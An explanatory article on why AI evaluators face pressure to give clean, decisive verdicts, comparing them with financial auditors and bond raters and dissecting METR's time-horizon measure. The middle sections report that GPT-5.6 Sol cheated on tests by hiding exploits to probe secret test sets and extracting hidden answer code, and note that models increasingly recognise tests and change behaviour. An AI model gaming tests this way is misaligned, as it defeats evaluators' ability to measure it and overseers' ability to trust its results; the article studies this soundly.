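# Why AI evaluators are pressed for clean, decisive answers, and what protects qualified ones

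## What evaluators are asked for and what they can say

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, or of how its developer handles risk, that ends in a written conclusion. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour, and also let outside organisations test them. An evaluator may test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a company's network or deceive the people who supervise it. The evidence is usually partial, because testers have limited time and access and work with artificial tasks. Yet the companies, regulators and customers who use the results often want one number, or a yes or no, which puts pressure on evaluators to give cleaner answers than their evidence supports. Sources of this pressure include how evaluators get work and funding, product launch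 dates, thresholds in company policies and laws, and developers' control over what evaluators publish.

### From task runs to a written conclusion

Evaluators typically give a system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests measure what a system can do, and others check for misbehaviour such as lying. Some evaluators examine a company's safety procedures instead of a model.

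In a hacking evaluation, the evaluator picks a capability and a set of tasks to stand in for it. These are often "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model attempts each exercise several times, because the same instructions can produce different results. A program or a person scores the attempts, and the evaluator calculates a success rate. Even this step can go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's results, and that scoring methods can introduce unnoticed biases.

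Drawing conclusions about the world from a success rate is harder. The Forum wants reviewers to check whether capture-the-flag exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just general microbiology. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. Even so, Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve some long-term goal.

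The last step is to compare the result with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which a company policy or a law requires some action. In the process the Forum describes, a developer first asks whether the model crosses the threshold and, if it does, whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. Both questions call for a yes or a no. The success rate behind the answer has a margin of error, and some conditions were never tested, so the evaluator has to decide how much of this to include in the written conclusion. Readers see that conclusion in the evaluator's own report or, often much shortened, in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model.

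### Who does the testing

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures how much AI systems can do on their own and assesses the risk that developers lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests what models know and can do in biology. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that Transluce, also a nonprofit, has agreed to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

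Commercial firms work alongside them. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, specialises in cybersecurity, and Vals AI compares models on legal, financial and other professional tasks. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, has begun working with Anthropic on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both started out as "AI Safety Institutes", and OpenAI still used that name when answering a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). OpenAI listed the two institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers and said they added "an additional layer of validation for key risks".

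Outside evaluations are additional to those of developers' own teams, who carry out the main assessments and know their systems far better than outsiders do. The Frontier Model Forum describes three purposes an outside evaluation can serve. In confirmation, the outsider checks the developer's tests and reasoning. In robustness, the outsider applies its own methods to the same safety claim. In supplementation, the outsider provides expertise the developer lacks. OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to arrive at a claim about some capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects ranged from offensive hacking to planning laboratory experiments.

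### Evaluator, client and relying party

Three parties have a stake in the conclusion. The evaluator tests the system or the developer's practices and reports what it finds. The client, usually the model's developer, commissions the evaluator or gives it access. It counts as the client even if it doesn't pay (METR, for example, says it accepts no compensation for this work). A relying party is anyone who acts on the conclusion without having seen the evidence, such as a regulator, customer, insurer or member of the public.

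Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need reliable ways to check developers' claims. They argue that publishing everything would not solve the problem, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. These relying parties therefore need someone else to examine the evidence for them. An insurer, for example, cannot go back to the data to see how firm a result is, so it cannot recover a caveat that the evaluator leaves out.

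The relying party also has to make a choice, and most such choices are binary. An insurer writes the policy or declines it, and a hospital buys the system or does not. The finding itself need not be binary, because a decision-maker can weigh a qualified finding against the consequences of being wrong. A qualified finding is stated with its uncertainty, its conditions and the gaps in the testing. A hospital and a toy company might read the same finding and rightly choose differently. An evaluator who reduces the finding to "safe" makes that choice for both of them.

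Clients also want findings that they can act on and that other people will believe. The Forum lists "actionable recommendations" among the marks of a good assessment and says that outside work can build stakeholder confidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company admits outside evaluators for the sake of public accountability. Because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, it asks them to share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Neither organisation asks for false certainty, and the Forum explicitly wants assessors to be open about limitations. Still, a developer with a model to release has more use for a decisive conclusion than an inconclusive one.

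The evaluator wants to be right and to keep its access. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says it tests models both to understand their capabilities and to pilot arrangements for third-party evaluation. Being right often means being vague about what the others want settled. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She writes that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control.

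### The four opinions of a financial auditor

Financial auditors faced the same problem long ago and have a fixed vocabulary for it. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives one of four opinions.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | What the auditor states |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified, or "clean" | The evidence is sufficient and shows no material misstatement | The accounts present the company's position fairly, in all material respects |
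| Qualified | There is a material but contained misstatement, or a contained gap in the evidence | The accounts present the position fairly "except for" a named matter |
| Adverse | Misstatements are material and pervasive | The accounts do not present the position fairly |
| Disclaimer of opinion | A gap in the evidence could hide material and pervasive errors | The auditor expresses no opinion |

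"Material" means important enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of the international standard, defines an error as "pervasive" if it spreads beyond particular items, affects a substantial proportion of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them. The auditor therefore judges both whether the problem is a known error or missing evidence and how far its effects extend. An auditor's "qualified opinion" is narrower than a qualified finding in AI evaluation, which may carry any number of conditions and error margins.

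The PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, regulates even single words. Its standard *AS 3105* requires a qualified opinion to contain "except" or "exception" and forbids "subject to", which the board considers neither clear nor forceful enough. Auditors must tie the exception to the possible effects on the accounts, so that readers learn what might be wrong with the figures as well as what the auditor could not inspect. If the client significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Under the Irish standard, the auditor first asks management to lift the restriction, takes a refusal to the people who oversee management and looks for another way to get the evidence. If the gap remains and could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws or, where that is impossible, disclaims. An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the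 accounts as a whole may not also give a clean opinion on one part of them.

An auditor has a recognised way to report "I could not find out", and a client who obstructs the work risks having that statement published. AI evaluators have no common equivalent. Those who spoke to NPR said no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include and leave out.

Borrowing the four opinions would only partly help evaluators, because an auditor answers an easier question. The PCAOB's *AS 3101* requires the auditor to judge whether accounts conform to a financial reporting framework, which is a body of written rules. A company facing a lawsuit that could ruin it may still get a clean opinion if the evidence supports management's analysis of the lawsuit and the company discloses it according to the rules. Evaluators have no comparable rules for judging the claim that a model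 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Auditors also don't use the four opinions equally. The university lecture *Auditors’ Reports* lists the clean opinion as the most common, which could reflect good accounts, pressure from clients or both.

In early 2023, METR's founding team, then part of the Alignment Research Center, tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. Some people took the work for an audit, but METR later stated that it had audited neither model and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team worked under a confidentiality agreement and had no right or duty to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would inform the decision to deploy. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks)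 and never saw the final version, and that a reliable judgement would require both. A financial auditor with such limited access would probably have had to disclaim an opinion. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by October 2026 six METR employees had office space and near-staff access to Anthropic's systems, and could publish findings that Anthropic could redact in part but not veto.

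### Favourable answers and decisive answers

Evaluators can face pressure to give a favourable answer, meaning a conclusion the client likes. They can also face pressure to give a decisive answer, meaning a single number or verdict without the qualifications the evidence calls for. The two pressures often occur together, but they don't have to.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can break into a well-defended network without human help, and an evaluator spends a week testing a new model against that threshold. "The model does not cross the threshold" is decisive and favourable to the developer. "The model failed the hardest exercises, but might succeed with more time and better tools" is favourable but qualified. "The model crosses the threshold" is decisive and unfavourable. "The model solved several of the hardest exercises, and none of those had live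 defenders, so the test cannot rule out that it crosses the threshold" is unfavourable and qualified, which makes it the least convenient of the four answers for anyone who has to approve a launch.

Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In May 2026, METR wrote in its original review of that section, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (METR, 2026). This is a clear verdict on Anthropic's argument, but it leaves open whether the risk is in fact low.

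METR's next large study of the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was far more hedged. It examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* printed these figures beneath the line "Pace of progress has doubled". METR added that it might be overstating the acceleration, which could be confined to well-specified tasks, and that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several readings. It is less clear whether the client liked the result. METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration, a finding the company would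 hardly welcome. Yet Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The pull toward favourable answers and the pull toward decisive ones may need different remedies. Paying evaluators from a neutral fund might weaken the first but do nothing about a regulator who needs a yes or no by Friday. The distinction also matters for evidence, since many studies of older evaluating professions measure how often examiners please their clients, not how often they drop their caveats. The two pulls can also work against each other. An evaluator with bad news and a client to placate may add qualifications until the bad news is hard to find, and Brundage and colleagues list softened negative findings among the things outsiders currently cannot detect.

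Sometimes the evidence supports a decisive answer. If a model breaks into a realistic, well-defended network, and the evaluator has checked that it had no help and that the exercise had no shortcut, the model has the capability. Repeated failures never show as firmly that a model lacks the capability, because a better prompt or more time might have changed the outcome. Despite the caveats in its November study, METR said it could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to build models, as the cause of the acceleration. Hedging that conclusion as heavily as the 1.9 estimate would have understated what METR knew.

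## How a qualified measurement becomes a single number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known result, the 50% time horizon. It defines this as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster, so the figure describes how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone.

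METR publishes its method, much of its data and many of its doubts, so readers can trace how test runs become a headline number. One example is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested before its release in summer 2026. METR's runs gave a horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on one scoring decision.

### Choosing and timing the tasks

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks that take a person from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. The suite largely leaves out the other people, background knowledge and changing goals that most jobs involve. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds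 of work. According to a note on the measure's limits by one of its main authors at METR (2026), horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

To measure how long a task takes people, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt it and averages their successful times. For the longest tasks, it mostly relies on estimates. When METR (2026) released the suite in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. A March analysis by METR (2026) suggests that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four, so a task listed at 16 hours could plausibly take five.

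The choice of tasks also affects the result. When the January suite replaced an older one of 170 tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to chance variation between runs. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were competing.

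A reader who sees only a number of hours learns none of this. The omission benefits developers who want to impress investors, because progress on tidy programming tasks can then be mistaken for progress on work in general. Choosing such tasks has a practical benefit for METR, because automatic scoring lets it put a model through about a thousand runs in a week or two.

### Scoring the runs

METR typically runs each task six to eight times and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, so a program that almost works gets the same score as no program at all.

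Averaging then hides how the successes were spread across tasks. In METR's example, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A company deciding what work to give the model would want to know which tasks fell into which group, and an average success rate can't show that.

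METR also has to decide what counts as a success. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to get a better score. GPT-5.6 Sol did this often. In its June post on the model, METR (2026) reports that the model hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a secret set of tests, and in another task extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic software.

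METR's standard rule is to count a cheating run as a failure. This suits a measure of how much legitimate work a model can do, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting the run as a success may overstate that ability, since finding a loophole isn't the same as doing the work, though it is a relevant skill if the worry is hacking. When METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate depends partly on the test.

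### Fitting the curve

METR turns the scores into a time by fitting a curve. For each model, the curve relates the chance of success on a task to the time a skilled human needs for it. The version that METR set out in March can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t / h is 1 and p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that one type of problem does not dominate.

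Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The figures in METR's March analysis imply a β of roughly 0.6 and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. With those values, the model should pass about 82% of one-hour tasks and 33% of 40-hour ones. Both horizons are points on the same curve. A developer advertising its model will prefer the 12-hour figure, but someone deciding whether to leave the model unsupervised may need the 70-minute one.

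METR gives a 95% confidence interval. To calculate it, METR repeatedly draws a new random sample of its task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and fits the curve again each time. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the horizon might change with a different sample of similar tasks. It doesn't cover every way the figure could be wrong, and METR explored several others in its March analysis using Opus 4.6.

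Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and these failures raised its estimated horizon. They made the curve shallower, which pushed up the estimate for long tasks. When METR changed the model's record to show only successes on tasks under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the record had improved. Using only the tasks METR has kept private reduced the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. Errors in the human task times may also have inflated the figure, perhaps by about 30% for the strongest models, though METR is very unsure of this.

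### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, about one working week. The table compares METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol with that threshold.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval | Verdict from the estimate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the threshold |
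| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the threshold |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None given | Above the threshold |

Every row uses the same runs of the same model, and only the change in scoring rule reverses the verdict. The first row would help a developer hoping to avoid the safeguards, and the last would help a campaigner calling for a halt. Anyone who saw only one row would have no reason to suspect that the others existed.

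The intervals make even the separate verdicts doubtful. In the first row, the interval's upper end is exactly at the threshold, and in the second, the interval extends far above and below it. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours, so METR would have to extend the curve beyond its data to estimate anything about a 40-hour task. METR wrote that it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Under this invented policy, the result is inconclusive.

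METR still assessed the risk, using further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence led it to believe that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing systems at software and research. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This was a reasonable use of partial evidence, but some of it came from tests by OpenAI, which was METR's client.

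The last step is the summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published two weeks after METR's post, covers Sol and two smaller models. In the introduction, OpenAI states that none of them reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level below Critical. OpenAI judged this under its own framework and did not need METR's time horizon to do so. But readers cannot tell from the sentence whether the models fell far short or were hard to measure. The summary gives OpenAI a clear basis for launching and spares its customers a long technical argument.

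### Claude Mythos Preview and the limits of the suite

METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When it added the result to its chart in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To estimate a horizon well, METR needs some tasks that a model usually passes and others that it usually fails, but very strong models fail too few tasks. Lee (2026) had described the same difficulty with Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The model's estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Because it could solve some of the hardest tasks, METR could not put a firm upper limit on its abilities. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months before. Lee concluded that nobody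 could tell whether progress had accelerated or the jump was a statistical artefact.

The phrase "at least" conveys part of this uncertainty, because it tells readers that the true figure could be much higher. It can also mislead them, since 16 hours is not a firm minimum and the interval goes down to 8.5. Mythos Preview's interval includes values on both sides of the invented 40-hour threshold, so its result would be inconclusive too.

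In November 2026 METR updated its tests again. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but people have to score them, so the result depends more on human judgement.

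### What the press and forecasters kept

Reports on GPT-5.6 Sol kept many of METR's qualifications. R&D World gave all three estimates, the interval extending to 11,400 hours, and METR's statement that none was robust. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported the range from 11.3 to over 270 hours and said METR trusted none of the values. eWeek put the dependence on scoring rules in its headline, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

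Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* also explained the scoring rules, but then called the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Mythos. The intervals for the three models (5 to 40, 5 to 66 and 8.5 to 55 hours) overlap heavily. Comparisons between models are somewhat more certain than the overlap suggests, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But they still can't support this ranking, because it uses the 11.3-hour figure, which METR itself would not rely on.

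Coverage of the general trend left out more of the qualifications. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of certain software tasks that models could complete half the time was doubling at that rate. In a profile of METR, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described these as tasks an AI agent could complete "reliably", although the success rate was only 50%. It did explain that the tasks cover only programming and AI research and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could replace.

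Summaries can also omit the period a trend covers. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. Using the newer suite, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review report, attributed a doubling every four months to the "original plot".

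The doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol probably survived so well because the failed measurement was the news, so a report could hardly leave it out. Error margins and scoring rules, by contrast, complicate a story about rapid progress. These few articles are not a representative sample, but specialists simplify too. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, first describes the measure on its page *METR Time Horizons* as the longest task a model can complete, then correctly explains the fitted curve. In fact, a model may fail tasks much shorter than its horizon and complete some that are longer.

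Developers and commentators both use the simpler figure. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed for higher horizons and that Wall Street investors study the chart closely. Alarmed posts spread on social media when METR published the Mythos result. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that one can infer little about reliability from a 50% success rate. He pointed out that scores at 80% were much lower and left plenty of room for improvement.

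Forecasters use the figures as inputs to their models. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable systems. The METR author who wrote about the measure's limits warned that such forecasts can be very sensitive to their assumptions. In the project's model, changing one assumption about how future horizons will grow can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to show which assumption is right. The measure has also reached policy discussions. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on AI's capabilities and risks.

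Missing context is common across AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models, and criticises the habit of reducing an evaluation to a model, a test and a score. In 96.5% of the combinations checked, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had no second figure to compare. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% limit in about half the cases.

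### What the number is good for

A single number is still worth publishing. It lets people compare models from different companies and follow change over several years, which is very hard to do with differently worded reports. It also makes evaluators and developers easier to hold to account. If a developer commits in advance to act when a score reaches a particular figure, outsiders can later see whether it did.

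A number calculated by a public method can also be checked. In early 2026, METR found a mistake in its own curve fitting, and correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Outsiders have also done their own calculations, including Fithian (2026), who reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. He found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but beyond that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. He recommends reading horizons alongside plots that show how well the measure fits the data.

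The long-term trend is much more certain than the figure for any one model. The pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, taking account of uncertainty in the human task times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. But such an error would affect every model equally, so it would move the whole trend line up or down without making it steeper. The doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

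In METR's limitations note, the author writes that the slope of the long-run trend mattered most, and that it made little difference whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. He also says he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that a 10% lead over the previous best model means very little to him.

A steady trend on METR's tasks does not establish how well models perform at work. Witkin argues that the tasks are too unrealistic, and the group of people METR timed too small and biased, for the results to tell us much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a partial check using the company's own research tasks. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A model with an 11-hour horizon on METR's suite should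 pass more than half of the tasks in both groups. This suggests that horizons from the suite overstate what models can do in everyday research, though it doesn't show that METR measured its own suite badly, because the two sets of tasks differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap is growing.

The horizon is also a poor guide to work that needs near-perfect reliability. A METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than the whole current suite contains.

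When a measurement is compared with a threshold, the distance between them matters most. METR puts the horizon of the original GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. No plausible change to the tasks, the scoring or the curve would bring that near a 40-hour threshold, so an evaluator could fairly report a plain "no". For GPT-5.6 Sol, that answer would depend on how METR chose to count the runs in which the model cheated.

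## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

METR, which takes no payment from developers, published all three of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lowest, 11 hours, would have suited OpenAI best. An evaluator that depended on OpenAI's fees would have had a financial reason to publish only that figure, because publishing all three could have led OpenAI to hire someone else next time.

In most older evaluating professions, the organisation under examination chooses and pays its examiner. This is the auditee-pays arrangement. Companies hire the accountants who check their books, and firms that borrow on the bond market pay the agencies that rate their debt. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party hires the auditor directly in every audit market they knew of.

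### How the money reaches the conclusion

An evaluator who wants the same contract next year has a reason not to upset the client. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on continuing demand from AI developers may lean toward favourable assessments.

An evaluator may also have other business with the developer to lose. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Andersen as an auditor that ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client. They add that an evaluator's staff may own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope for a job there later.

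A client that can choose its examiner does not need to pressure anyone, because it can hire one known for leniency. This works even if every examiner is honest, since some sincerely read doubtful evidence more generously than others, and clients will tend to hire those examiners.

In the safety framework it used in 2025, OpenAI promised outside testing of a model only if the company itself thought the release warranted it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Even when a law requires an audit, it can let the developer choose the auditor. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with it, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Under that wording, the developer hires the auditor, and the auditor has to think about renewal every year.

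### When softening a finding pays

A simple condition brings these pressures together. Softening a finding pays when

V × g > d × L

where V is the value of the evaluator's future business with the client, g is the amount by which softening raises the probability of keeping that business, d is the probability that someone detects the softening, and L is what the evaluator then loses.

The following numbers are invented. An evaluator expects a client to bring in $2 million over the next few years. It estimates a 60% chance of renewal after an honest report and 90% after a softened one, so g is 0.3 and softening is worth $600,000. If caught, it would lose $3 million of work elsewhere, but the chance of being caught is only 2%. Now suppose an independent body starts re-checking a random 20% of reports without warning.

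| Arrangement | Gain from softening | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Does softening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No re-checks | $600,000 | 2% | $60,000 | Yes |
| Re-checks that always expose softening | $600,000 | 21.6% | $648,000 | No |
| Re-checks that expose it half the time | $600,000 | 11.8% | $354,000 | Yes |
| No re-checks, but the client cannot choose its evaluator | $0 | 2% | $60,000 | No |

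Re-checks only just work in this example, and they fail if the checkers miss half of what the evaluator softened. Taking away the client's choice of evaluator works without any re-checks, because g falls to zero. But it would not stop a client from offering a bribe or an evaluator from skipping some of the work.

Duflo and colleagues built a formal model along these lines for pollution audits, in a 2012 draft of their paper. In the model, a regulator bars any auditor it catches filing a false report. An auditor who escapes detection has future business worth V, of which ΔV comes from its new name for leniency. To buy a false report, a polluting plant must therefore pay the auditor

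qV − ΔV

on top of the price of an honest one, where q is the probability of detection. If q is close to zero, this amount is negative and the false report is the cheaper of the two. The plant compares the cost of a false report with the cost of cleaning up and with the fine that an honest report would bring, and takes the cheapest course. Better detection can therefore reduce pollution as well as false reporting, but only at plants where cleaning up costs less than the fine.

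The simpler condition also applies to decisive answers. A client may be more likely to rehire an evaluator who gives clean verdicts, in which case g is positive for leaving out a caveat. A missing caveat is harder to detect than a false reading. Repeating the measurement exposes a false reading, but a report without its caveats may contain no false numbers. To catch the omission, a re-checker would have to compare the published conclusion with the evaluator's records.

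### Bond ratings after a change of payer

Until July 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings of corporate bonds. S&P then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) used the change as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Anything that affected bonds in general should have affected both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them suggested that S&P's switch to charging issuers was the cause.

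Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. The increase averaged about 20% of a rating category and appeared only in bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose weaker credit gave the issuer more reason to want a better grade. In their summary of the study (2011), Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in 1974.

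*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that once the agencies charged issuers, their ratings predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to ratings from agencies that investors paid. Some of the higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information rather than favoritism toward issuers. But this does not yet explain why ratings rose only where the fees or the stakes were high.

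On either reading, the study is evidence only about favourable answers. S&P gave each bond a single letter grade both before and after the change, so nobody could have seen a shift toward more decisive answers.

### Experts who believe they work for one side

Changing who pays an examiner changes many things at once, including how closely the examiner works with the client and whose side the examiner believes it is on. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, isolated the effect of that belief. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and randomly led some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. Each expert scored the offenders on two standard risk-assessment instruments.

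Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average expert on the prosecution side would have scored an offender higher than about 80% of experts on the defence side did.

The effect was stronger on the PCL-R, which asks the expert to judge things like whether a person is "superficially charming". On the Static-99R, which requires less judgement, the difference was statistically significant in only one case out of four. That detail comes from a blog post, RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side* (2013), which is a weak source. If it holds, allegiance should do little harm when a program checks whether a model found a hidden piece of text, and more when a person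 judges whether a developer's safeguards are good enough.

Nobody had promised these experts further work, although some may have hoped for it. The condition treats softening as a calculated choice, but much of this bias was probably not calculated, and the threat of a penalty cannot easily deter people who don't know they are softening anything. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores, and that most still thought other experts were the vulnerable ones. Public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

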